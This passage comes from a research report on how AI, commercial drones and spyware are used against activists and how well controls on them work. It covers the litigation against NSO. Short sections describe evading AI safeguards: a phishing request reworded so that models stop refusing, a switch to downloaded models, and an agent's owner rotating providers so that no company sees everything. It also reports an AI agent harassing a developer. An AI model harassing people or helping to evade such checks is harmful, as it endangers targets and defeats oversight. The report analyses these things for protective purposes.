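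Shambaugh concluded that personal harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". His case supports the last claim less well than the first two, because he recognized the author as an AI agent, published his own account quickly and seems to have protected his reputation. Someone with less technical knowledge might have had more trouble. The news site Ars Technica covered the case in an article that contained AI-fabricated quotes and later withdrew it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

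Harrison and Wisniak warn that governments could escape blame by claiming an AI agent acted on its own. A company or an investigator could make the same excuse, which would be hard to disprove without the agent's private logs.

### How many cases involve a private actor and an activist

Among these incidents, the number of confirmed cases in which a private actor used AI against an activist or organizer is zero. Several come close:

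| Case | State or private | Why it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 and 2026 | Private, for profit | Criminals were after money |
| Platform for spying in Iran and the Gulf | Commercial developer, client unknown | Anthropic banned it before use |
| Dossiers in Mali | Consultant working for a state | No activist identified as a target |
| "Peer Review" | Apparent seller, with a claimed state customer | No individual target identified |
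| Attacks on Chinese dissidents and Rushan Abbas | State | No private actor identified |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | Private | Not an activist, and the owner denies intent |

The count of zero covers only published cases, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. An AI company is more likely to notice someone breaking into 17 organizations than a manager asking for a summary of one employee's public posts. A phishing email that a hired investigator writes with AI may contain nothing that identifies the model or the client. The state cases do show that the tools work against activists, and the only part that required a government was access to phone records or police databases in some cases.

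### Whether cheap human labor could do the same

People committed all of these harms before language models existed, and human labor can be very cheap. The table estimates how much AI saves, using click rates from the phishing trial at TU Braunschweig and the seven minutes a person spent on each email in that trial. The wages are assumptions.

| Who writes the email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
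|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.03 | 10% | $0.30 |
| Expert paid $50 an hour | $5.83 | 24.2% | $24 |
| Worker paid $2 an hour, as good as the expert | $0.23 | 24.2% | $0.96 |
| Worker paid $2 an hour, only as good as the AI | $0.23 | 10% | $2.33 |

AI is about 80 times cheaper than the expert, but only three to eight times cheaper than the low-paid worker. For a client with one target, even the expert's email costs almost nothing compared with the roughly $2,400 per victim that Aviram Azari's clients paid for hacking. That client might well prefer a human writer, whose emails work more than twice as often as AI's. The savings matter most to someone who wants to reach thousands of people.

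Company reports also partly support the objection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders mostly added AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's 2026 report concluded that AI-written content did not in itself make a campaign succeed, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it mattered more. The Chinese operation claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts drew more than 300 shares or comments.

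The objection is weaker where the work takes skill or many people. Low-paid workers don't necessarily know how to break into a company network, and a team of analysts has to be hired, managed and trusted to keep quiet. In the extortion case, one person with an AI agent did the work of a team. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. If the same is true of private actors, employers and companies would target the same kinds of people but could afford to watch more of them.

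### What AI companies' controls have achieved

AI companies can refuse requests, ban accounts, check who their users are and report what they find. Their published results show that these measures have disrupted some operations, but there are no figures for how much misuse they miss.

Refusals were easy to avoid in 2024. Heiding and colleagues found that most models would not write a "phishing email" but would write the same text when asked for just an "email". The models never refused to research a target. Building a better filter would be hard, because a good phishing email looks just like an honest one.

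Refusing one request may not stop the operation behind it. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. By the end of the month, the same user had asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help.

Bans can come early enough to matter, as with the platform for spying on people in Iran and the Gulf, but the ban in the extortion case came late. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated checks and its own investigations. It doesn't know how many offenders it missed or how many returned under another name, which limits what that number shows. OpenAI has described a Russian influence operation that came back after a ban.

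Identity checks could make it harder for banned users to return, but they don't stop someone from using another customer's access. One ShinyHunters attacker stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. No identity check is known to have stopped any of the operations described in these reports.

Reporting has clearer benefits. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies, and OpenAI's detailed accounts let outsiders compare an offender's claims with what appeared online. But an activist whose name appears in a banned user's prompts may never find out, even if the company reports the account. Apple and WhatsApp, by contrast, warn people targeted with spyware.

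All of these controls depend on the offender using a company's own service. In the TU Braunschweig trial, the researchers profiled their targets and wrote the personalized emails with downloaded models on one graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $120 for about 4,000 emails. They used a company's model, GPT-4o, only to generate fictional profiles and phishing emails for training one of the downloaded models. OpenAI could have refused or noticed that step, but not the writing of emails to real people. In Mali, the authorities installed their surveillance platform locally with other models after the ban. Klein told Axios that other offenders had also switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble.

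Even on commercial services, someone can split an agent's work among providers. MJ Rathbun's owner rotated between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

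## What incident records show about attacks with commercial drones

A small commercial drone that costs less than $1,000 can carry a weapon over walls and guards to reach an organizer. Armed groups in Colombia and Pakistan now launch drone attacks several times a week, mostly against soldiers and police. Some drones have hit politicians' homes, and in December 2026 a drone attack killed a Colombian community leader, although it is unclear whether the attackers targeted him. People still pilot these drones, and AI seems to have had little to do with the rise in attacks.

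### What a drone can do without its pilot

Most of these drones are quadcopters, four-rotor machines sold for photography and filming. A quadcopter can watch a house, drop something on it or crash into it. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) describes how Iraqi insurgents used drones to bypass ground security and attack the residence of Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi in 2021. It also notes that the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had scouted them with a drone.

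A drone's software can take over different parts of the pilot's work:

| Task | What the person does | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting by hand | Steers throughout, usually by watching the drone's camera | No |
| Flying to set coordinates | Enters a location, which an ordinary autopilot reaches by satellite navigation | No |
| Following a moving target | Picks someone or something on the screen, and software keeps it in view | Yes, but camera drones already offer a simple version for filming |
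| Recognizing a type of target | Tells the software to look for people or vehicles | Yes |
| Recognizing one person | Supplies pictures of the target | Yes, and it is hard from the air, where faces look small and are often hidden |

To send a drone to a house, an attacker needs the address but not AI, because a house doesn't move. In some countries, people-search sites sell addresses.

AI would be more useful against a target away from home, because the drone would have to tell that person from everyone else in the street. A skilled pilot can already do this by eye. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) includes footage from a Russian drone chasing a man through a market in Kherson, Ukraine. The pilots there serve in a state's army and have years of practice that few private actors have.

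Some newer drones trail a thin optical fiber that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Russia first used them in Ukraine to get around jamming, which blocks radio signals. They are harder to stop than ordinary drones but no more autonomous, since a person still steers them.

### Attacks on the homes of known people

On 27 November 2025 a quadcopter attacked the home of Anwar Zeb Khan, a provincial lawmaker in northwestern Pakistan, and injured one of his guards. Khan was in Peshawar at the time and blamed "unknown individuals", according to Dawn's *PTI MPA Anwar Zeb Khan says one injured* (2025). On 28 April 2026 a drone dropped explosives on the home of Malik Liaquat Ali Khan, a district leader of the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz (PML-N), while children were playing in the courtyard. The blast injured his son and two nephews, one of them critically. Liaquat Ali Khan was not in the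 courtyard, and nobody claimed the attack, according to Dawn's *Three injured as quadcopter hits PML-N leader’s house in North Waziristan* (2026).

Each drone struck a politician's house, so both attacks look like attempts to kill or warn that politician. But both also harmed other people.

The case closest to the targeting of an activist was in Tibú, a Colombian municipality near the Venezuelan border. Ever de Jesús Pantoja was a leader of the community action board, an elected body that represents residents, in the rural district of La Selva. At about 3 p.m. on 2 December 2026, a drone attack destroyed his house, killed him and injured three of his relatives, including a three-year-old child. Neighbors had to evacuate the injured because medical teams have great difficulty reaching the area, according to Minuto30's *Ataque con drones a una casa en Tibú* (2026).

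These attacks and two others on Colombian homes differ in how much they reveal about the intended target:

| Home | Date | People harmed | Was a particular person the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar Zeb Khan, Pakistan | November 2025 | A guard injured | Probably |
| Malik Liaquat Ali Khan, Pakistan | April 2026 | Three children injured | Probably |
| Ever de Jesús Pantoja, Colombia | December 2026 | Pantoja killed, three relatives injured | Unclear |
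| A house in Pacelli, near Tibú | November 2026 | Not established | Unclear, but three drones hit the same house |
| Crisanta Albarracín Ruiz, Colombia | 2026 | Albarracín killed, aged 76 | Nothing suggests it |

Semana's *Despiadado ataque de tres drones cargados de explosivos contra una casa* (2026) reports the Pacelli attack, and Pulzo's *Murió mujer de 76 años por ataque sufrido con drones en Catatumbo* (2026) reports Albarracín's death. According to Pulzo's headline, she was doing housework.

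One of these five cases may have been a drone killing of an activist because of who he was, but none has been confirmed as such. The five cases are examples, not a complete count. None of the victims appears to have been a union organizer, but such a case would be easy to miss because the main Colombian statistics sort attacks by whether they hit soldiers, police or houses, not by the victims' occupations.

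#### Whether the attackers chose Pantoja

Noticias RCN's *Asesinan a líder comunal en ataque con explosivos lanzados desde drones* (2026) describes explosives launched from drones against the home of Pantoja, a community leader, which suggests that the attackers meant to hit it. Minuto30's *Ya son 140 los líderes asesinados en 2026* (2026) reports that Indepaz, a Colombian research institute that records killings of activists, listed him as the 140th leader or human-rights defender killed in the country in 2026, but the listing doesn't show why he was killed.

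Other evidence suggests the attack was on the area in general. La Opinión's *Tibú sigue asediada por los ataques con drones* (2026) reports that the device "fell" on the house and describes such attacks as indiscriminate. The next morning, a drone destroyed another house in Tibú and injured several people, some of them elderly. A third house had been hit the weekend before.

Two guerrilla forces, the National Liberation Army (ELN) and Front 33, are fighting over the municipality. Front 33 is a group of dissidents from the FARC, the rebel army that signed a peace deal in 2016. El País' *Cuatro muertos deja ataque con drones en Tibú, Norte de Santander* (2026) reports that, according to first inquiries, the ELN carried out a drone attack meant for Front 33. This was probably the attack on Pantoja's house, since another version of the headline gives four victims rather than four dead, which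 matches the one death and three injuries there.

Both explanations can be partly true. An armed group may attack a village to drive out its rival and pick the house of a leader it accuses of helping the other side. Global Voices' *The technological transformation of Colombia's armed conflict* (2026) describes how armed groups have taken over community WhatsApp groups and used them to share photos and profiles of local leaders they accuse of collaborating. These accusations have been linked to threats, forced displacement and targeted killings. In a small rural community, most people know where the head of the community board lives, so it takes almost no effort to identify and locate a leader, and a drone makes it cheaper and safer to reach the house.

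### Why responsibility is hard to establish

The person behind a drone attack can be harder to identify than a gunman, who may be seen by witnesses or confess, as one did in the Cáceres case. A drone's pilot can be far away when it strikes. Identifying the attacker is even harder in northwestern Pakistan because militants and the security forces fly similar quadcopters. Basit (2026) explains in *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones' Diffusion into Pakistan's Threat Landscape* that the Pakistani Taliban (TTP) long avoided claiming its drone attacks, partly so that it could blame the state when civilians died.

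In May 2025 a drone strike in North Waziristan killed four children. No group claimed it, and residents blamed the army and protested for a week. The army denied responsibility and blamed the TTP. The TTP announced its own drone unit that December, but it has a reason to stay silent about an attack that injures children, so its silence after the April 2026 attack is weak evidence about whether it was responsible. A politician's private enemy could also buy a quadcopter, though there is no evidence of one in either case.

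#### The Gaza aid flotillas

Attacks on activists at sea raise the same problem, but the suspect is a state. In May 2025, explosions in international waters off Malta damaged the *Conscience*, a ship that activists planned to sail to Gaza. The organizers blamed Israeli drones, which Israel did not confirm. In September, fires broke out on two boats of the Global Sumud Flotilla, another attempt to bring aid to Gaza, off the Tunisian port of Sidi Bou Said. Tunisian authorities initially rejected the organizers' claim that a drone had caused the first fire, but called the second a planned attack.

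That October, CBS News reported, citing two US intelligence officials, that Israeli forces had launched drones from a submarine and dropped incendiary devices on both boats, with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's approval. If so, these were state attacks on boats carrying activists, and they don't show what a private actor can do.

#### Attacks on communities in Mexico

In Mexico, private actors carry out drone attacks, but there too the target is often a place rather than a particular person. Nahua residents of Santa María Ostula, on the coast of Michoacán, have repeatedly accused a cartel of attacking them with explosive drones. The community has its own armed guard, which resists the cartel. An attack on such a village may be meant to break its organization without singling out any one organizer.

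### How common the attacks are

The first known lethal drone attack in Colombia took place on 23 July 2024. A grenade dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy at a football field in El Plateado, a stronghold of FARC dissidents, according to Primicias' *Así ocurrió el primer ataque letal con un dron en Colombia*. Attacks have since increased steeply, but counts differ.

The Guardian reports that the conflict-data project ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defense ministry recorded 61 and 333. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41. iefimerida's *Κολομβία* (2026) reports 358 attacks in 2026 by 23 November, slightly more than one a day.

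The UN (2026) counted 121 drone attacks in Colombia between January and May, with the monthly number rising from 13 to 32. The army was the target in 38% of them, the police in 21.5%, and homes in 11.6% (about 14 attacks). The country's ombudsman also counted 121, up from 49, and said the attacks had killed 21 people and injured 145, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026).

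Most of the activists killed in Colombia must have died in ways other than drone attacks. Indepaz recorded 140 killings of activists by early December. If these were spread evenly over the year, more than 60 took place between January and May. Drones killed 21 people in those months, including at least one police officer. Even if all the others were activists, they would make up only about a third of the activists killed in that period.

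Attacks on civilians may have become more common since then. The humanitarian group Vivamos Humanos documented at least 145 in three months, according to an AI-written summary published with Minuto30's article on Pantoja's death. El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026) gives an average of one attack every 20 hours, or about 110 in three months, so the figures may cover different periods or kinds of attack. Vivamos Humanos expects between 115 and 140 more from December to February.

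The army remains a major target, with more than 120 attacks in the same three months, according to Semana's *Más de 120 ataques con drones con explosivos ha recibido el Ejército* (2026). If both three-month counts are right, they add up to about three-quarters of the 358 attacks reported for almost the whole year. That would mean either that attacks have risen very sharply since the summer or, more likely, that organizations count them differently. Some may count each explosive, while others count each attack, which can involve 20 explosives.

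In Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, police recorded more than 100 militant drone strikes in the first half of 2026. Most hit police stations, checkpoints, convoys and the homes of anti-Taliban militia members. The strikes on homes suggest that militants use drones against known opponents, although militia members are fighters or former fighters rather than activists.

Greenwood also keeps a worldwide database, *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians*, which carries a warning that it is incomplete and not fully validated. "Targeted" there means aimed at civilians, not necessarily at a particular person. Greenwood believes such attacks have become far more common since early 2024, partly because fighters in Ukraine and Russia share videos, software and technical advice on open social media.

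### What an attack costs

Militants in Pakistan pay between $200 and $1,000 for a quadcopter, according to Basit. That agrees with Kozlowskyj (2025), in *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*, who puts commercial drones at under $1,000. Assuming that each of the 121 Colombian attacks used up one $1,000 drone, the cost of the machines alone would be:

**121 × $1,000 ÷ 21 = about $5,800 per death**

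This is about a quarter of the apparent payment of $22,000 in the Cáceres case. The comparison is very rough, because some attacks used many drones and a drone that drops its explosive can be reused. More importantly, the 21 dead include anyone the drones killed, whether or not they were the intended target, while the gunmen in Honduras killed the person they had come to kill. Killing one chosen person by drone would probably take more attempts and cost more.

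An armed drone attack also takes skill and a safe place to prepare. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan has published five manuals on drones, but Basit found that it had not used armed ones because it has no safe place to obtain and test them. The TTP has such a refuge in Afghanistan, along with training from al-Qaeda. A company that wanted to attack an organizer this way would need similar skills and space, or would have to hire an armed group that had them. None of the attacks described here has been traced to a paying client.

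### Whether armed groups use AI guidance

Global Voices reported in April 2026 that the modified commercial drones used by Colombian armed groups do not incorporate AI, and called the conflict "a war still conducted by humans". The attacks since then do not clearly contradict this. The Spanish edition of the UN's drone update (2026) describes one assault on soldiers with at least 15 drones as a swarm, but each drone could have had its own pilot. It also mentions that authorities found and disarmed an explosive drone near a military air base. The drone was guided by optical fiber, which would have made it hard to jam, but a person would still have steered it.

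Basit describes the drone skills of militants in Pakistan as rudimentary and expects AI to improve them. Kozlowskyj made a similar forecast in October 2025 but thought widespread insurgent attacks on civilians were unlikely in the following three months. Colombian figures as of late 2026 suggest that such attacks can become common without any advance in autonomy.

AI may already make drones easier to fly. Paterson and Khalil say that assisted navigation and object recognition reduce the skill an operator needs, and that drones in Ukraine can track and strike targets with the help of AI. They also say that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced programming, specialist knowledge and places to test it. Those requirements are much less of a barrier to a group that buys or copies a finished system. If software that picks out people from the air became as easy to get as a camera drone's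 follow mode, a group could attack without a skilled pilot for each drone.

### What the controls have achieved

Arrests before an attack have the clearest results of any control on drones. Technical controls mainly protect airports, bases and other important sites, and few would help someone at home.

#### Flight limits in the drone's software

Software called geofencing used to stop many drones from flying in certain areas. DJI, the Chinese company that makes about 70% of the world's consumer drones, replaced these limits with warnings in the United States in January 2025. That November, it said it would remove the hard limits worldwide, leaving pilots to decide whether to fly there.

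The change matters for airports and prisons, but it probably made little difference to activists, because the restricted areas did not cover ordinary homes and attackers could disable the limits. A manufacturer could in theory block flights over the homes of threatened people, but attackers could then use the list of restricted locations in every drone's software to find those homes.

#### Remote identification

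US rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number and the position of the drone and its pilot or launch point. Police can use the broadcast to find a careless pilot or connect a drone with its registered owner. The broadcast can't stop an attack already under way, and an attacker can switch it off or build a drone without it.

In 2024, the year US regulators began to enforce the rule, about 350 drone intrusions were reported at 100 American military installations. Paterson and Khalil write that weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators. An activist who reports a drone over the garden is unlikely to get a better investigation than a military base does.

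#### Import bans and sales rules

Pakistan bans drone imports, but Basit reports that militants buy parts from local electronics markets and online shops, and smuggle in the rest from Afghanistan. They carried out more than 100 drone strikes in half a year, so the ban has not stopped them from getting drones, although there might have been more strikes without it.

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission added DJI to a list that blocks the sale of its new products, but the listing does not cover drones that people already own. In Colombia, three ministries proposed rules in July 2025 on the import, sale, use and registration of drones, according to the UN's mine-action service (UNMAS, 2026). Registration might help trace a buyer, but a group that already smuggles weapons and drugs could probably smuggle drones too.

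#### Jamming

Jamming blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. Since 2025, Colombia has been building a national anti-drone system that combines jamming with sensors. Attacks have kept rising, though the system may have stopped some that the counts leave out.

Jamming that protects one site can endanger its unprotected neighbors, as may have happened during an attack in Cúcuta in November 2026. Drones flew toward the regional police headquarters, and police jammers reportedly threw them off course. The explosions damaged more than 60 homes about 20 meters away and injured a couple and their baby, while the police compound suffered only minor damage, according to *Illegal armed group carries out first urban drone attack* (Alsema, 2026).

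Private individuals usually can't use jammers. Australia, for example, bans owning or using them, with narrow exemptions, because they can also disrupt phones and emergency radio. The US Safer Skies Act of December 2025 gives state and local police more power to stop drones, but only around certain sites. Detection equipment covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, which would be expensive even for one household.

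#### Nets

Ukrainian towns near the front have hung nets over roads to catch drones. A net works against drones guided by software and against those flown by a person, whether over radio or optical fiber. In many places, a household could put one up without special permission. It is less clear how well a net would protect a farmhouse from falling explosives, and an organizer would still have to walk out from under it. Everyone nearby would also see that the person inside expects an attack.

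#### Arrests before an attack

Police have stopped several drone plots before launch. In 2024 they arrested a teenager in Arizona who was planning to attack the Phoenix Pride parade with an explosive drone. In October 2025 Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials, and the next month Australian police arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone. These cases come from Paterson and Khalil, whose research project the Australian Federal Police funded. The cases show that investigators can find plotters who are still gathering materials, but not how many plotters go undetected or whether the attacks would have worked.

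Arresting an attacker before a strike protects the target both at home and at a march, but it requires police who can investigate and are willing to protect that person. In Tibú, where medical teams struggle to reach the wounded, police are unlikely to search a guerrilla workshop before every attack.

People there need advice on how to survive a drone attack, but Greenwood says many organizations avoid giving it for fear of getting it wrong. Greenwood agrees that the risk is real and has seen several pieces of sound advice become dangerous when the technology suddenly changed. Greenwood therefore argues that specialists should review such guidance constantly.

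## What happened after controls on spyware were applied

A control on spyware has worked if it reduces infections, raises the attacker's costs, stops a vendor or customer, or gets redress for victims. Technical measures have the clearest record, because they have blocked known attacks. Courts and governments have cost vendors money, but NSO, Candiru and Intellexa kept operating after penalties. Very few victims have received redress.

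| Control | Fewer infections | Higher costs for the attacker | Vendor or customer stopped | Redress for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates | Yes, until the vendor finds another flaw | Probably | No | No |
| Lockdown Mode | Yes, against at least one known attack | Probably | No | No |
| Threat notifications | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Helped to end Paragon's work in Italy | Give victims a first piece of evidence |
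| *WhatsApp v. NSO* | Not shown | Yes | No | None for the people targeted |
| Greek convictions | Not shown | Not yet, sentences suspended | Not shown | Recognition by a court, under appeal |
| US restrictions and sanctions | A temporary drop in Predator activity | Probably | No | No |

The vendors are private companies, but every customer investigators have identified in these cases is a state, so the results may not apply to spyware sold to a private client.

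### Security updates

Once someone discovers an attack, the maker of the phone or app can update its software to block the exploit. This protects everyone who installs the update, including people who don't know they are targets. Apple issued an update for more than a billion devices to fix one flaw that Citizen Lab discovered, according to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026).

After a security update closes one way into a phone, a spyware vendor can look for another. WhatsApp's lawyers told a US court that NSO had used three methods to install Pegasus through the app, switching to a new one each time WhatsApp blocked the last. The court agreed that NSO had repeatedly redesigned its software to get around security fixes. In September 2024, Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development, answered "this is our business" when a lawyer asked whether the company still worked on circumventing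 WhatsApp's security.

Updates can still raise the price of each attack, because the vendor must spread the cost of an exploit over fewer targets. Suppose an exploit chain costs $2 million. That is about $1,400 per phone if customers use it on 1,400 phones before someone discovers it, but $20,000 per phone if they use it on only 100. At $20,000, it would be too expensive to use against every member of a protest movement, but a government might still pay to read one leader's messages.

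Exploit prices have risen, which suggests that phones have become harder to break into. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits and resells them to governments, offered up to $3 million for an iPhone or Android exploit in 2019 and up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. These are advertised prices, and stronger demand could also have raised them.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in September 2022 for people who might face mercenary spyware. Updates can only repair known flaws, so Lockdown Mode gives attackers fewer ways to reach unknown ones by turning off features likely to contain them. It blocks most types of message attachment, link previews, some complex web technologies and FaceTime calls from strangers. It also blocks wired connections to a computer while the phone is locked.

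The best evidence that Lockdown Mode works comes from PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click attack that NSO's customers began using in October 2022 and that Citizen Lab described in April 2023. For a short time, Lockdown Mode users saw a warning when someone attempted the attack. NSO may later have found a way to suppress the warning, but Citizen Lab had not seen the attack succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode.

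In September 2023 Citizen Lab found another zero-click attack, which it called BLASTPASS, on the phone of someone who worked for a civil-society organization in Washington. Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode would block it. That confirmation rests on engineers' analysis of the exploit, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier case, in which real targets had Lockdown Mode turned on.

Neither case provides a success rate for Lockdown Mode, because Apple does not publish how many people use it or how many attacks it has stopped, and laboratories examine only a small number of phones. People who turn on Lockdown Mode may also be more careful in other ways. An attack that got through might be sophisticated enough to leave few traces.

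Lockdown Mode also makes some websites load slowly or break, and it blocks attachments that organizers who receive documents from strangers may need. It can't remove spyware already on the phone, and the security company Jamf showed in 2023 that malicious software could make an infected iPhone falsely appear to be in Lockdown Mode. It works only on Apple devices, so it would not have stopped the Windows program that Candiru's customers used against Al Jazeera.

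WhatsApp has a similar option called strict account settings. It blocks attachments from people outside the user's contacts, silences calls from unknown numbers and turns off link previews. Meta recommends it to anyone who expects a sophisticated attack, but has not published evidence that it has stopped one.

### Threat notifications

Since November 2021 Apple has warned people in more than 150 countries that someone may have targeted them with mercenary spyware. The warning usually comes after the attempt, so it rarely prevents the first infection. But it can prompt recipients to have their phones examined, replace them, turn on Lockdown Mode and tell their contacts that someone may have read their messages.

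Apple's warning to the Serbian student activist came after the student's messages had been stolen, but it helped expose an attack that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Not every warning exposes an attack. Citizen Lab said in October 2026 that it was still investigating the case of the former prosecutor Rade Bajić.

WhatsApp's warnings have had the widest effects. In 2019 Citizen Lab helped WhatsApp contact people whom NSO's customers had attacked, and found more than 100 human-rights defenders and journalists among them. WhatsApp's warnings in early 2025 led to the Italian inquiry into Paragon's spyware. In 2026, reports from users led Meta, WhatsApp's owner, to deceptive messages that it linked to NSO.

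No study has compared outcomes for people who receive a spyware warning with outcomes for similar targets who don't. Apple won't say what triggers a particular warning because that could help attackers avoid detection. This secrecy makes sense while Apple is only warning its users, but it is a problem when a company has to prove its findings in court.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

In May 2019, attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to target about 1,400 users with NSO's Pegasus spyware. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in California that October, beginning the longest legal test of a spyware vendor. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2021, and in January 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal.

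In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled, without a trial, that NSO had violated federal and Californian hacking laws and broken its contract with WhatsApp. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code, taking it apart to learn how it worked. It then built a modified version of the app and used it to install spyware on targets' phones through WhatsApp's servers.

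#### How $167 million became $4 million

The jury only had to decide how much NSO should pay. On 6 May 2025, it awarded $444,719 in compensation and about $167.25 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, according to Villegas Bravo (2025) in *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*.

In October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). That is exactly nine times the compensatory damages. Courthouse News reported that Hamilton wrote that the ratio could not be higher because there was not enough basis to call NSO's behavior "particularly egregious".

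The reduction changed the price of the attack:

**Jury's award: ($444,719 + $167,254,000) ÷ 1,400 ≈ $120,000 per target**

**Reduced award: ($444,719 + $4,002,471) ÷ 1,400 ≈ $3,200 per target**

A government customer might barely notice an extra $3,200 per target. The cap was based on WhatsApp's losses, so it did not reflect the harm to the people targeted. Hamilton had also kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the trial, and the jury did not consider whether they were activists or journalists.

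The award belongs to WhatsApp and Meta, and the people attacked in 2019 have no share in it. Meta has begun to fund the Spyware Accountability Initiative, which supports forensic research, help for users and advocacy. This funding may help future targets.

#### The injunction

NSO seemed far more worried by the permanent injunction that Hamilton granted on 17 October 2025. It had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", and it appealed in November, calling the order "catastrophic", according to Smalley (2025) in *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case, saying it is ‘catastrophic’*.

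To get the injunction, WhatsApp had to show that it faced harm that money could not repair. NSO argued that WhatsApp was complaining about harm to its users, not to itself. Hamilton decided that WhatsApp was also harmed, because part of what it sells is privacy. NSO's statements helped WhatsApp's case. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, had testified that NSO still had ways to install Pegasus, and its lawyers acknowledged that NSO had never suggested that Pegasus had stopped collecting WhatsApp messages.

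The order bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, or developing or selling technology that interacts with the platform, without written permission. NSO must also delete any code that depends on WhatsApp. MLex (2025) reported in December that Hamilton had refused to suspend the order during the appeal.

But the injunction does not protect other companies' apps. The attack on the Serbian student's phone came through Apple's iMessage after the order took effect. According to Starks, it was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab confirmed by forensic examination. NSO was still in business, although it had predicted otherwise.

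#### The contempt motion

On 8 June 2026 Meta announced that it was asking Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for violating the injunction. It accused NSO of creating test accounts and groups on WhatsApp and trying to trick people into opening links to malicious websites. Meta said it had disrupted the attempts, and it published three web domains so people could check whether they had received similar links elsewhere. It did not announce any confirmed infections.

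Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October. WhatsApp had relied on a written statement by Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, who attributed 23 new accounts to NSO. Blaich said the accounts' registration patterns, device information and connections to known NSO servers matched earlier NSO testing. He did not disclose the details, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

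A finding of civil contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. She found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove that NSO violated the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it.

#### Proof and secrecy

WhatsApp told the court that revealing how Blaich had found the accounts could make it much harder to fight spyware companies. If NSO learned which registration pattern had exposed the accounts, for example, it could change the pattern. Without those details, Hamilton could not check the accusation. Apple faced a similar problem in its own lawsuit against NSO, which it dropped in September 2024 to avoid exposing "vital security information", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

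NSO benefits from its own secrecy. WhatsApp argued that NSO routes its activity through servers that hide its identity, then uses the resulting uncertainty as a defense, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026). When Hamilton granted the injunction, she agreed that NSO's silence about how it collected messages had unfairly left WhatsApp to work it out, but a year later WhatsApp still had to prove any violation.

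Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". But without the high standard of proof, a large technology company could get a competitor or critic punished on the word of one employee whose methods nobody could examine.

Courts can reduce the problem. A judge can seal evidence from the public, but the defendant's lawyers and experts usually have to see it to respond. A neutral expert could test the methods and report only the conclusions. That would keep more of the detail from NSO but make it harder for NSO to challenge a mistake.

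NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Twelve civil-rights organizations filed briefs supporting WhatsApp in May 2026. By early December, no decision on the appeal had been reported, and neither had any appeal by WhatsApp against the contempt ruling. If NSO wins its appeal, it could avoid even the $4.4 million and the injunction.

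### Cases brought by the people targeted

Journalists at the Salvadoran outlet El Faro sued NSO in California in November 2022. They alleged at least 226 Pegasus infections among the outlet's staff between June 2020 and November 2021. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because he thought it belonged in a foreign court, but an appeals court sent it back for further consideration. On 30 September 2026 the district court dismissed it again. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists, reports in *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they intend to appeal.

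After almost four years, the suit had not forced NSO to name the government that targeted El Faro. WhatsApp could show that NSO had attacked its servers in California and broken a contract. A journalist whose phone was infected in El Salvador has a weaker connection to the United States, even when an American company made the phone and its software.

#### The Greek convictions

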